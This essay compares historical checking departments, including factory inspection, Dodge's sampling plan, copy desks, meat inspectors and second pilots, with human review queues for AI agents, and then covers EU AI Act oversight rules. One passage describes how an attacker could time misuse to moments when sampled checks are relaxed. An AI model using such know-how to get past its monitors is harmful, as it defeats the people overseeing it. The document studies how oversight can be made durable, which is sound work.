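The computer industry had planned for a different future. From about 1975, manufacturers had promoted "office automation", in which managers and secretaries would share files and messages through a network of powerful workstations. Xerox launched its Star in 1981 at $16,595 per workstation, plus printers and servers. The machine was remarkable, but it was slow and expensive, and it sold badly. Managers could refuse a new way of working much more easily than typists could. In a survey from around 1979, only 3 of 21 firms said that word processing had changed managers'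 jobs in any way.

In 1984, an industry analyst predicted that Wang would be the third-largest computer company by 1990, but by then it was close to bankruptcy. Networks, shared files and email became common in the 1990s, mostly because companies added them piece by piece to ordinary personal computers. Promoters of office automation had correctly predicted that managers would have keyboards, but they were wrong about which products would bring this about and how soon.

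Cheap computers decentralized only some office work. Typing went back to the departments, but over the same period companies gathered customer service into call centres and sent clerical jobs abroad.

### Typists and secretaries after the centres

In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) adjusted US census figures to a single set of job categories to make them comparable across decades. The table combines their figures with a 1999 count from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

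| Year | Secretaries | Typists | Stenographers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.01 million | 0.06 million | 0.43 million | 1.50 million |
| 1960 | 1.54 million | 0.55 million | 0.28 million | 2.37 million |
| 1970 | 2.88 million | 1.04 million | 0.14 million | 4.05 million |
| 1980 | 4.06 million | 0.80 million | 0.09 million | 4.95 million |
| 1999 | – | – | – | 3.46 million |

The figure for typists in 1950 is probably much too low. Hunt and Hunt had to convert it through two later sets of job categories, and the number of typists is unlikely to have grown ninefold in ten years. The 1999 count comes from a different survey, so the 30% fall from 1980 to 1999 is approximate.

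During the 1970s, when the centres were supposed to make the private secretary obsolete, the number of secretaries grew by about 1.2 million. The occupation added more jobs between 1972 and 1980 than any other, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982). The number of typists fell by nearly a quarter over the decade, before personal computers could have had much effect. Some of this may reflect changes in job titles. Hunt and Hunt suspected this was true of stenographers, since operators who transcribed dictation in word processing centres did stenographers' work under another name.

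These totals gave little reason in 1980 to expect a decline, and even in 1986 Hunt and Hunt projected that new technology would not reduce demand for clerical workers. Yet by 2025 the United States had 40,400 word processors and typists, about 4% of the number of typists in 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* projects that the number will fall another 34% by 2035, the steepest decline of any occupation it lists.

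Secretaries have lasted longer because typing was only part of their job. Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive* reports 2.22 million of them in 2023. Medical transcription, a descendant of the dictation pool, also survives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) reports 43,900 medical transcriptionists in 2024 and projects that speech recognition will reduce their number by about 5% over the decade.

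Typing therefore outlasted the typing pool. People who write letters and reports now do most of the typing themselves, with software to correct spelling and lay out the page. The change mainly harmed women, who held over 98% of jobs as secretaries, stenographers and typists in 1980. National totals can't show how many of them moved into other work, retired or lost their jobs, or whether business letters now contain more mistakes than they did when a specialist typed them.

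### Where the comparison with AI oversight fails

A typist produces a document, whereas a reviewer judges something that another person or a machine has produced. When managers began typing their own letters, the letters still got typed. If a company lets an AI agent act without review, the agent's work still gets done, but there may be nobody looking for mistakes. The history of typing shows that producers can take over a production task from a central group, but not that they can check their own work equally well.

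The word processing centres are a closer comparison because they did include some checking. The western office of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US air traffic, opened a centre in 1976 with nine staff. According to EDP Analyzer, one was an editor who proofread everything the six typists produced. EDP Analyzer also reported that police officers in Longview, Texas, dictated their reports to typists and then marked corrections on the drafts themselves.

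This worked because an officer knew what he had seen and what he had meant to say. He might overlook a wrong date, but he had the knowledge to catch it. People who use AI often lack that knowledge. Someone who asks an AI system to summarize a contract they haven't read can't tell from the summary that it leaves out an important clause. A single user also sees too few cases to notice a pattern like the bias in Darapaneni and colleagues' lending log.

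Nobody was trying to deceive the typist or proofreader, either, whereas attackers adapt to get past an AI system's checker. Handing the work to the author therefore carried no comparable risk.

Managers also had no need for an independent typist. Some worried that a centre would make their letters less confidential, and they wanted a typist who knew their habits and followed their wishes. Personal computers removed the separation between author and typist, which had been a drawback. A review queue can benefit from such separation, because a separate reviewer has no stake in finishing the job.

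Companies created word processing centres to share expensive machines, but in a review queue the machine is cheap and human attention is scarce. As AI gets cheaper, it produces more work to review, which makes the shortage worse.

Annotation pools are more like typing pools, since their workers produce something, often away from the people who use it. But a developer can't judge a rating as easily as a manager could judge a typed letter, because the developer needs the rating to learn which answer is better.

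### What the typing pool can still teach

A successful arrangement can still be temporary. Coast Federal's centre saved money and kept its staff, but that could not protect this kind of centre once typing machines cost less than they had in 1974. Why a company gathered its review work in one place is a better guide to how long the review queue will last than how well the queue runs. If only a few people have the right software or training, the queue could disappear once more people have them, but if the reviewer must be independent of the person doing the work, better software doesn't remove the reason for the queue.

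Rapid growth is weak evidence of permanence. The forecast of 35,000 centres came a few years before cheap personal computers made sharing unnecessary. Companies are most likely to build central groups while a technology is new, costly and hard to use, which is also when nobody yet knows how ordinary workers will use it. Central groups can also return when another unfamiliar machine arrives, as Kleinschrod's centres did half a century after Leffingwell's pools.

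Predicting that an arrangement will end is easier than predicting what will replace it. By 1980, many people could see that typing would not stay in separate centres, but a company that bought a network of $16,595 workstations for that reason would have made an expensive mistake. Similarly, even if a review queue is temporary, the automated system proposed to replace it may be the wrong one.

The word processing centre went from new to outdated in about fifteen years, yet tens of thousands of people still worked as typists forty years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that technology will displace jobs gradually, as it has in the past, and usually more slowly than technologists expect. It also acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change. Jobs for AI reviewers could likewise linger after the oversight arrangements they belong to are outdated.

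Finally, work moved out of a central group still takes someone's time. Before Longview's police department hired typists to take dictation, its patrol officers spent half an hour to two and a half hours a day typing reports. The police chief estimated that dictation gave the department 49 more hours of patrol every day, equivalent to hiring six officers. A company that closes a review queue and asks its employees to check the AI's work themselves may save the reviewers' salaries, but it should also count the hours those employees spend checking.

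## Checking departments that were broken up

Several kinds of department resembled an AI review queue more closely than the typing pool did, because their main job was to find mistakes. Factories had inspectors, punched-card offices had verifiers, software companies had testers and newspapers had copy desks.

These cases were chosen because the department shrank or closed, so they can show what tends to replace central checking, but not how often such departments end. Financial audit, for example, is still a separate check.

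### Factory inspectors

Early factories had inspectors, but these reported to the supervisor of the production department they worked in. Juran (1995) explains in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 1* that when American factories adopted Frederick Taylor's methods, they put output first and quality suffered. Managers then moved the inspectors into a separate central department under a chief inspector, which the production supervisors bitterly opposed.

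One of the largest such departments was at the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System. Around 1928, 5,200 of Hawthorne's more than 40,000 employees worked in quality. *The Hawthorne Works* (Weber, 2002) describes central inspection sites at the ends of the production lines.

The new departments kept defective goods from customers, but they also changed who felt responsible for defects. When a bad product got out, senior managers tended to ask the chief inspector why he had let it through, and less often asked the production manager why he had made it that way. At Hawthorne, the production departments concentrated on schedules, productivity and piecework earnings, and left quality to the inspectors.

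Statistics first reduced the amount of inspection. In 1926, a team from Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed that Hawthorne use probability theory instead of rules of thumb to choose its samples, and Hawthorne did. In the Second World War, US military inspectors often tested every unit, which required a huge workforce that was hard to recruit and train, so the armed forces adopted sampling tables based on Bell's.

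The Bell team also brought the control chart, which Walter Shewhart had devised to show whether a process had changed. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces a memo in which Shewhart explains that the chart should show whether variations in the percentage of defective equipment are significant. Suppose 2% of a factory's parts are usually defective and it tests 400 a day. It expects to find about 8 defective parts a day, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 16. The factory therefore has no reason to act if it finds 12, but has a good reason to check the machines if it finds 20. Statistical process control is the use of such charts to correct a process before it makes many defective parts.

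The charts drew little interest at Hawthorne. Juran thought the plant's problems were too basic for them, since its layout was chaotic and its planners had no idea of measuring how much a process varied.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Deming's all-or-none rule works only if a company knows its defect rate. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, published a plan in 1943 that uses the results of inspection to decide how much to inspect. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out how it works:

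1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row, i, have passed.
2. Then inspect only a fraction, f, of the items, choosing them without bias.
3. As soon as a sampled item fails, return to inspecting every item and start counting again.

If a constant share p of items is defective, and inspectors replace every bad item they find with a good one, the average share of items inspected is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

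The term (1 − p)^i is the probability that i items in a row will pass. When it is close to 1, inspectors soon return to sampling, and F stays close to f. When it is close to 0, they almost never complete a clean run, so they inspect nearly everything. The share of items that are still defective after inspection is p(1 − F).

The table shows the results for a plan that requires 50 good items in a row and then samples one in ten.

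| Defective before inspection | Share of items inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The worst result comes at a defect rate of about 4%, which is high enough to matter but low enough for inspectors to keep returning to sampling. On average, no more than about 2.2% of outgoing items will be defective, whatever the defect rate, as long as it stays constant.

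A company could run a review queue this way. A new AI agent would start with full review, move to lighter review after a run of good work, and return to full review after a mistake. But the plan has weaknesses that would matter more in a review queue than in a factory.

One problem is staffing, because the number of items to inspect jumps tenfold when a sampled item fails. At a defect rate of 1%, a spell of full inspection lasts about 65 items on average, and the next begins about 1,000 items later. Hryniewicz regards these frequent switches as the plan's weakest point. In 1951, Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This version tolerates isolated defects but gives less protection when a process suddenly gets worse, so they also proposed one in which inspectors check the next four items after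 any defect.

The plan also responds only to the defects that inspectors notice. Suppose 10% of items are defective and inspectors miss half the defects in the items they check. The plan then reacts as if the defect rate were 5%. Inspectors check 59% of the items instead of 96%, and 7% of the outgoing items are defective instead of 0.44%. In a review queue run on Dodge's plan, approval fatigue would therefore make reviewers miss more mistakes and also cause the plan to give them fewer outputs to check.

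The 2.2% ceiling assumes a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without this assumption the plan still guarantees a ceiling, which is 15% with the settings above. Hryniewicz cites a later analysis that explains the worst case by imagining an "evil demon" who knows what the inspector is doing. The demon sends 50 good items during full inspection, then only bad ones. On average, the first bad item the inspector samples is the tenth, so nine bad items get through in every 60.

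Critics have called this case unrealistic. That is fair for a factory, but an attacker who could tell when an AI company had relaxed its checks would have good reason to behave like the demon. A company that used Dodge's plan against misuse would have to keep secret when it tightened or relaxed its checks, and it would still need other protection against attacks that do serious harm the first time.

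### From sorting defects to preventing them

Sampling didn't break up the inspection departments, which according to Juran gained status after 1945. Wartime shortages had led companies to put volume first, and once customers had a choice again, they complained about poor quality. Many companies responded by adding staff specialists to the department and having its head report to the vice president for manufacturing. But when the government contracts that had paid for the new statistical programs ended, companies reviewed the programs' costs and cut most of them back.

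Competition from Japan did more to change American companies' minds. In the early 1980s, David Garvin of Harvard Business School compared American and Japanese makers of room air conditioners. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reports that the American manufacturers had a median of 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, while the Japanese median was below 1. The Japanese rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times better. Flower (1990) adds that exhaustive testing did not guarantee high quality in Garvin's study, although many people thought it did.

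The factories differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show what would happen if an American factory simply dismissed its inspectors. Juran, in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*, credits Japanese managers, who took charge of quality themselves, trained staff at every level and improved their processes year after year. Groups of workers called quality circles helped solve problems. Toyota also let assembly workers stop the production line when they saw a fault, so they and their supervisors could deal with the cause before it affected more cars. This gave workers authority as well as responsibility, because they could put quality ahead of the day's output.

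Many American companies copied the easier parts. Some told their workers to "do it right the first time", although most defects came from the way managers and engineers had set up the work. Others relied on training in statistical process control. Eastman Chemical trained 10,000 people in it, but many had no chance to use it and forgot much of it. Juran judged that most of the quality programs of the 1980s fell well short of their goals and that some delayed companies' progress by years. A few companies had outstanding results, and they usually used several methods at once and had senior managers closely involved.

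Factories therefore only partly broke up central inspection. They spread much of the responsibility for quality to other departments, but final inspection survived.

### The second typist

Offices that used punched cards had a more expensive check. After one operator typed a record onto a card, a second typed the same record on a machine called a verifier. According to the IT History Society, IBM's 056 verifier of 1949 compared the second typing with the holes in the card and cut a small notch in the card's edge if they matched.

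IBM's *Data Entry Marketing Guide* (1969), written for its sales staff, calculates the cost for a customer that processed 70,000 invoices a week with 17 card punches, 12 verifiers and 29 operators. The total was $15,313, evidently per month, since each operator cost $450. Operators noticed about five out of six of their own typing errors, so retyping on the verifiers was mainly meant to catch the rest.

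IBM proposed to replace most of this equipment with display screens connected to a computer. The computer would check a record while the operator still had the invoice in hand. It would multiply the quantity by the unit price, so nobody would have to retype those figures to verify them. Customer and invoice numbers would include a check digit calculated from the other digits, which usually wouldn't match if the operator had mistyped one of them.

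With the screens, 22 operators could do the work of 29, but the total cost fell only about 3%, to $14,809. The company would save $3,150 in wages and spend most of it on equipment and computing, much of it from IBM. Even by the seller's own estimates, checks built into the tool were only slightly cheaper at first.

Faster correction was a better reason to change. In another of IBM's examples, 15% of a magazine publisher's transactions contained errors. About 80% of the publisher's data-entry costs came from finding the original documents, correcting the records and processing them again. IBM estimated that screens would cut the cost of the job by 20%, even though the publisher would pay IBM 40% more in rent.

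The cheapest option for the invoices was an optical reader that could read handwritten numbers, at a total cost of $10,544. IBM assumed the machine would reject 20% of the documents and that operators would enter these by hand, an early form of exception handling. But the saving depended on salespeople writing clearly. If typists had to copy the orders before the machine could read them, the cost rose to $16,506, more than the company was already paying.

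A check in the entry screen finds only mistakes that break a rule. If an operator enters another customer's valid number, the check digit is still correct and the screen accepts it. A second typist working from the same invoice would probably notice. Neither method would catch a quantity that the salesperson wrote down wrong. IBM recommended recording data where the transaction happened, because copying it later gave people another chance to make mistakes. For fields that a program couldn't validate, IBM's system still let operators type the data a second time.

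IBM's figures are cost forecasts, so they provide no evidence on whether more errors reached customers' files after the change. The change also meant that data entry stopped whenever the computer did, unless the company paid for a backup.

### Microsoft's testers

Software companies faced a similar choice about who should test their programs. Microsoft employed many testers and began replacing some of them with automation years before 2014. BetaNews' *Microsoft Lays Off 62 Windows Testers* (2005) reports that the company had already cut 93 test positions in its Windows Server division the previous September. Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, doubted that automated tests could cover all the ways an operating system interacts with hardware and other software.

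By then, many of Microsoft's testers were programmers. They wrote automated tests and the systems that ran them, while developers wrote the product. In *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, Gergely recalls that teams commonly had one such tester for every two developers. In 2012, Gergely's team, which was building Skype for the Xbox One, had twelve developers and six testers, plus a lead for each group.

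On that team, a developer would hand over a finished feature, and the tester would find a bug and send it back the next day. This might happen several times. Some developers thought that testers should write even the simplest tests, although the developers knew the code better. Gergely compares the result to two teams with different goals. Juran similarly describes factories where production departments left quality to the inspectors.

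Faster releases made the delays harder to accept. In early 2014, Gergely joined a Skype team that released a new version every day. The team officially had six developers and three testers, but the managers quietly had all nine write both the product and its tests. The former testers were still useful for pointing out unusual situations the developers hadn't considered.

Microsoft formally retired the role in mid-2014, around the time it announced its largest layoffs up to then. *Microsoft to slash 18,000 jobs over the next year* (Kell, 2014) puts the cuts at about 14% of the company's workforce. Most were in the phone business Microsoft had bought from Nokia, but many testers also lost their jobs. Testers who stayed became software engineers. The search engine Bing, which had made the change earlier, still had a separate group that tried out the product as a user would.

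After merging its developers and testers, the group that made Visual Studio Team Services, a set of online tools for programmers, also replaced nearly all of its tests. It had built up tens of thousands of the old tests over eight years. A full run took most of a day, and engineers then spent hours working out which failures were real. Many of the new tests were small and checked a single piece of code. Brian Harry, a senior engineer there, wrote in 2017 that the group was starting to see better quality, faster work and happier engineers.

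Harry's account is encouraging, but he helped make the change, and he gave no count of the faults that reached customers. Gergely also thinks the change went well for online services, but notes that Windows needs a different approach. A company can correct a website within minutes, whereas a faulty operating system may already be on millions of computers.

Gradual release reduces that danger. A company sends a new version to a small group of users first and continues only if it causes no serious trouble. This moves part of the testing after release, and it works only if someone notices what the first users report. In October 2018, Microsoft halted a Windows 10 update after it deleted some users' files. People in its public preview program had reported such losses before the release, but Microsoft overlooked them. The failure shows how a company can collect the right warning without having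 anyone whose job is to find it. It doesn't prove that Windows became less reliable without its testers, since Windows also had serious faults before 2014.

### The copy desk at The New York Times

Newspaper copy editors traditionally read an article after another editor had assigned and shaped it. They corrected grammar and style and looked for factual mistakes and gaps in logic. In the years before 2017, several American newspaper chains had moved this work from individual papers to regional centres. The New York Times instead closed its separate copy desk.

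The desk had 109 copy editors, and the plan left fifty-some positions, according to The Outline's *The revolution will not be proofread* (2017). The newspaper's two top editors, Dean Baquet and Joe Kahn, called the old system a leftover from a newsroom built around print deadlines. They said it was costly and slow, and they wanted to spend more of the money on reporters.

*New York Times Will Offer Employee Buyouts and Eliminate Public Editor Role* (Victor, 2017) reports that a single group of editors would now handle every aspect of an article, and another editor would look it over before publication. When staff protested, Baquet and Kahn replied that they were eliminating a "free standing copy desk", not copy editing itself, according to *Why hundreds of New York Times employees staged a walkout* (Bangor Daily News, 2017). Their distinction between form and function also applies to AI oversight.

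But keeping the function takes time and skill as well as a new job description. The copy editors wrote that it was unrealistic to expect the same quality from half as many people. Reporters complained that the paper's trials of the new system had been too brief and never run under real pressure. More than 100 editors, mostly from the copy desk, applied for the new positions. A July memo published by Poynter (2017) said most would get one, but a "significant number" had not.

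Both sides were making predictions, so their arguments don't show whether more errors reached readers afterwards. Counting the paper's published corrections wouldn't settle the question, because a newspaper corrects only the errors that someone notices and reports. In the same reorganization, the Times abolished the position of public editor, who investigated readers' complaints about its journalism and was one of the people best placed to notice if quality fell.

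### What took the departments' place

Four replacements recur in these cases: prevention at the source, checks built into the tool, sampling and exception handling.

| Case | Prevention at the source | Checks built into the tool | Sampling | Exception handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Better processes, workers who can stop the line | Automated inspection | Dodge's plan and others | Full inspection after a failed sample |
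| Punched cards | Recording data where the sale happens | Check digits and arithmetic | – | Operators enter what the reader rejects |
| Microsoft | Developers test their own code | Automated tests | Release to a few users first | – |
| The New York Times | One editor handles the whole article | – | – | – |

The Times had the fewest substitutes. It asked a smaller group of editors to do two jobs and kept a second reading, but its plan included no new method of finding mistakes. A company that closes an AI review queue and tells employees to check the output themselves does much the same. If it first adds automated tests, limits what the agent can do and samples the results, it has a better chance of continuing to catch mistakes.

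Delay was often as strong an argument for change as the checkers' salaries. IBM's publisher spent most of its data-entry budget on returning to old documents, Microsoft's developers waited days for a tester's answer, and the Times wanted to publish online without the steps it had needed for print. Central checks that had once kept pace with the work delayed it when it sped up. AI agents speed work up further, so their reviewers are likely to face even stronger pressure.

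Even so, organizations rarely eliminated separate checking entirely. IBM's plan for the invoice company kept one card verifier for small jobs, Bing kept its user testing, and the Times kept a second editor. The remaining checkers mostly handled what the new methods did badly, such as judging whether a product made sense to a user.

None of these cases offers a reliable count of errors before and after the change, partly because the old departments produced much of the evidence. Inspectors counted defects and testers logged bugs, so closing a department can make quality look better because fewer people are recording faults. IBM's screens were an exception, since the computer could collect error statistics automatically. A company that plans to close a review queue can plant known mistakes in the work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and repeat the test on whatever replaces them.

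## Checks that lasted and the laws that protect them

Employers were free to shrink the departments that inspected parts, retyped punched cards and edited newspaper copy. Some other checks have lasted through several generations of technology. Government inspectors still examine every carcass in American slaughterhouses, and airliners still carry two pilots. These examples were chosen as selectively as the earlier ones, but they are good evidence against assuming that every AI review queue is transitional.

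### Meat inspectors

Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act in 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants. The act requires government inspectors to examine each carcass after slaughter, and a plant can't sell the meat without their mark. Inspectors traditionally looked at the carcass, felt the organs and cut into lymph nodes to find signs of disease.

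By the 1980s, the main danger was bacteria, which nobody can see or feel. The National Research Council warned in *Meat and Poultry Inspection* (1985) that the traditional method couldn't detect them. In 1993, hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* killed four children. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture ordered plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, control them and keep records. It also introduced tests for bacteria. The inspectors stayed on the line because the 1906 act still required them.

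The department then tried a pilot program in which plant employees sorted the carcasses and inspectors supervised the employees. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the program broke the law because inspectors would be "inspecting people not carcasses". The department put an inspector back at the end of each line, and the court accepted the revised pilot in 2002.

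That compromise became the model for voluntary new systems for poultry in 2014 and hogs in 2019. Plant employees now remove unfit animals and trim defects before the inspector sees the carcass. A large hog plant running at 1,106 animals an hour once needed seven inspectors on the line and now needs three, so the inspectors' combined time per hog has fallen from about 23 seconds to 10. In poultry plants, one inspector may watch 140 birds a minute, or one every 0.43 seconds. Other inspectors work away from the line, checking sanitation and the plant's records.

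It is hard to tell whether this made meat safer. The department's inspector general reported in 2013 that, after about fifteen years of the hog pilot, officials hadn't properly assessed its effect on food safety. The law kept an inspector in front of every carcass but didn't set a minimum time for inspecting it.

### The second pilot

A long-distance airliner in the 1940s could carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The flight engineer, who watched the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems, lasted longer. US rules required an engineer on airliners over 80,000 pounds until the mid-1960s, when the Federal Aviation Administration replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. Two pilots could then fly jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 without an engineer.

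The main American pilots' union wanted a third crew member on the next generation of jets. In July 1981, a presidential task force on crew size concluded that two pilots could fly them safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third. Airlines had flown two-pilot jets for over fifteen years by then, so the task force had a long accident record to examine. Newer cockpits also reported system faults automatically, taking over much of the flight engineer's monitoring.

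Manufacturers have since proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots on all jet airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the new arrangement could be as safe. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's results from interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators.

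One difficulty is noticing that the pilot at the controls has fallen ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect this. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is confused but still conscious. A colleague can notice sweating or an odd decision and ask about it. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow to detect illness during a cruise, when even a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time.

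The sleeping pilot isn't an immediate backup either. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The simulated procedure barred the woken pilot from flying or making decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey, and several called a fixed wait unrealistic. The solo period also lasted 150 minutes, which is slightly longer than healthy pilots usually go between toilet visits.

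In one scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake was discovered only when the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues thought a computer could cross-check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for the full range of checks that a second pilot provides.

The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that solo flying is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't supplied details of their planned systems. In a simulated engine fire, crews whose solo period had just ended performed as well as other crews, although the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started. Airport Technology reported that pilot unions also opposed the idea, but the unions have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers.

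EASA responded by focusing its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. Any reduction in crew would depend on experience with that technology. An AI company could likewise run an automated check alongside its human reviewers before removing any of them.

### Financial auditors

Nineteenth-century auditors often checked a company's books by vouching, or matching each entry with a receipt, invoice or other document. As companies grew, this became too expensive. "Changing Audit Objectives and Techniques" (R. Gene Brown, 1962) traces the change. Until about 1905, most auditing was detailed checking. By the 1940s, auditors relied on testing samples and gave close attention to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own errors. One such control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it.

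Sampling works well for controls that a company uses often. Suppose an auditor picks 59 payments at random and finds that the right person approved every one. If the company had broken its rule in 5% of cases, the chance of finding no violations in the sample would be 0.95^59, or slightly under 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below 5%. The auditor would need almost the same sample size for ten million payments as for ten thousand. A sample this small would almost certainly miss a single huge fraud, so auditors also examine the largest items individually.

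Audit failures changed the method further. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including inventory. Its auditors had followed the accepted practice of the time, which didn't require them to look in the warehouses. The profession soon made it standard for auditors to observe inventory and confirm debts with customers. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of larger public companies to report on internal controls as well as the accounts.

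The separate auditor survived all of this partly because of the law and partly because investors and lenders wanted somebody other than the managers to vouch for the figures. George Benston found in "The Value of the SEC's Accounting Disclosure Requirements" (1969) that independent accountants already audited 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, several years before federal law required it. Better accounting software doesn't remove the need for a separate auditor, because managers can still enter false figures.

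A check that is legally independent can still have a conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a reason not to upset its client. AI developers that pay for outside audits create a similar conflict. The US regulator that inspects audit firms estimated that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had too little evidence for at least part of its opinion. The regulator tends to choose riskier audits, and too little evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but the figure suggests that a check's legal status doesn't show how well it works.

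### Telephone operators

AT&T's operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Their history helps explain why a central group can last long after a machine can do its job, though checking wasn't the operators' main work. An automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T's Bell System began large-scale automation only in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

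*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, explains the delay. A machine could take over the operator's central task of switching calls, but AT&T had built its other work around operators, who once made up over half of its workforce. To let customers dial for themselves, the company had to change telephones, numbers, directories, billing and the layout of its exchanges. It also had to connect automatic exchanges with the remaining manual ones and teach customers to dial.

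Because of cost, automatic switching paid off first in large cities, where manual switching was most complicated. Going from a thousand subscribers to ten thousand raises the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to about 50 million. A call in a large city might also have to pass through two operators at different exchanges. In a small town, one operator could handle the calls cheaply for decades. Automation spread as the equipment became cheaper and the areas it served grew.

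Telephone automation spread slowly across the country but happened suddenly in each city. In "Answering the Call of Automation" (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T automated more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, eliminating most operator jobs in the cities where it did so. Later groups of young women found other work, often in offices and restaurants, but women who were already operators were more likely to have a lower-paid job or no job ten years later.

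Other work can come to depend on an AI review queue in the same way. If a lender's reviewers also answer customers' questions, notice faulty records and train new staff, software that approves loans doesn't do all their work. The lender may keep the queue for years without needing it to catch errors.

### What makes a check last

Legal mandates protect a check most directly. Meat inspectors kept their place on the line because a court enforced an old statute against the department that employed them. But legislators and regulators can change the rule, as happened with flight engineers. Employers may also keep a mandated job while cutting the time and attention it receives.

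The need for independence lasts longer because better technology doesn't remove the conflict of interest behind it. A slaughterhouse loses money when it condemns a carcass, and a manager may profit from false accounts. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands, by contrast, is usually checking work done for their own benefit. If an automated check catches more of the dangerous commands, there is little reason to keep asking the developer to approve them. A customer has much more reason to want a separate reviewer when a lender may wrongly freeze their account.

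Liability helps a check last when the organization that would save money by removing it would also have to pay for the resulting harm. Investors can sue auditors, and the Enron scandal destroyed the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Liability can also produce a check that exists mainly for show, because a signed approval is useful in court even if the signer had no time to read the case.

Aviation catastrophes are so rare that any replacement for the second pilot is hard to test, which protects the second pilot's role. If a particular fatal failure happens once in ten million flights, airlines would need about 30 million flights under a new arrangement without that failure to be 95% confident that the arrangement was at least as safe. Simulators can shorten the wait, but only for emergencies that somebody has thought to simulate. Human checks on AI systems with access to a power grid or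 bank payments may last for the same reason.

Ties to the rest of the organization mostly delay a role's removal. No law required AT&T to keep its operators, and callers didn't need someone independent to connect them. The company let most of the operators go once it had rebuilt its other work around automatic switching. An AI review queue that survives only because other departments depend on it will probably also be removed once those departments adapt, even if that takes decades.

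### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union is making some AI oversight mandatory. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or help the police, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A coding agent on a developer's own machine is normally not in this category.

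Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The provider may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or both. The safeguards must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and notice when it behaves abnormally. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to ignore or reverse an output and halt the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

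These rules do not require a person to approve every output. The AI Act would allow a bank to let software decide routine applications while trained staff monitor the results and step in when necessary. The European Commission's *Article 14* is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. This exception covers many of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

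The EU has postponed these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply by 2 August 2026 and those in regulated products by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Other systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

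The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems is long compared with how quickly AI products change. Anthropic took less than five months to go from previewing Claude Code's automated check to making it the default on several plans. Many of the oversight arrangements that Article 14's drafters had in mind may have changed by the time it applies, so it helps that most of the article doesn't prescribe a particular arrangement.

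### Article 22 of the GDPR

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has limited automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as refusing a loan does. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions.

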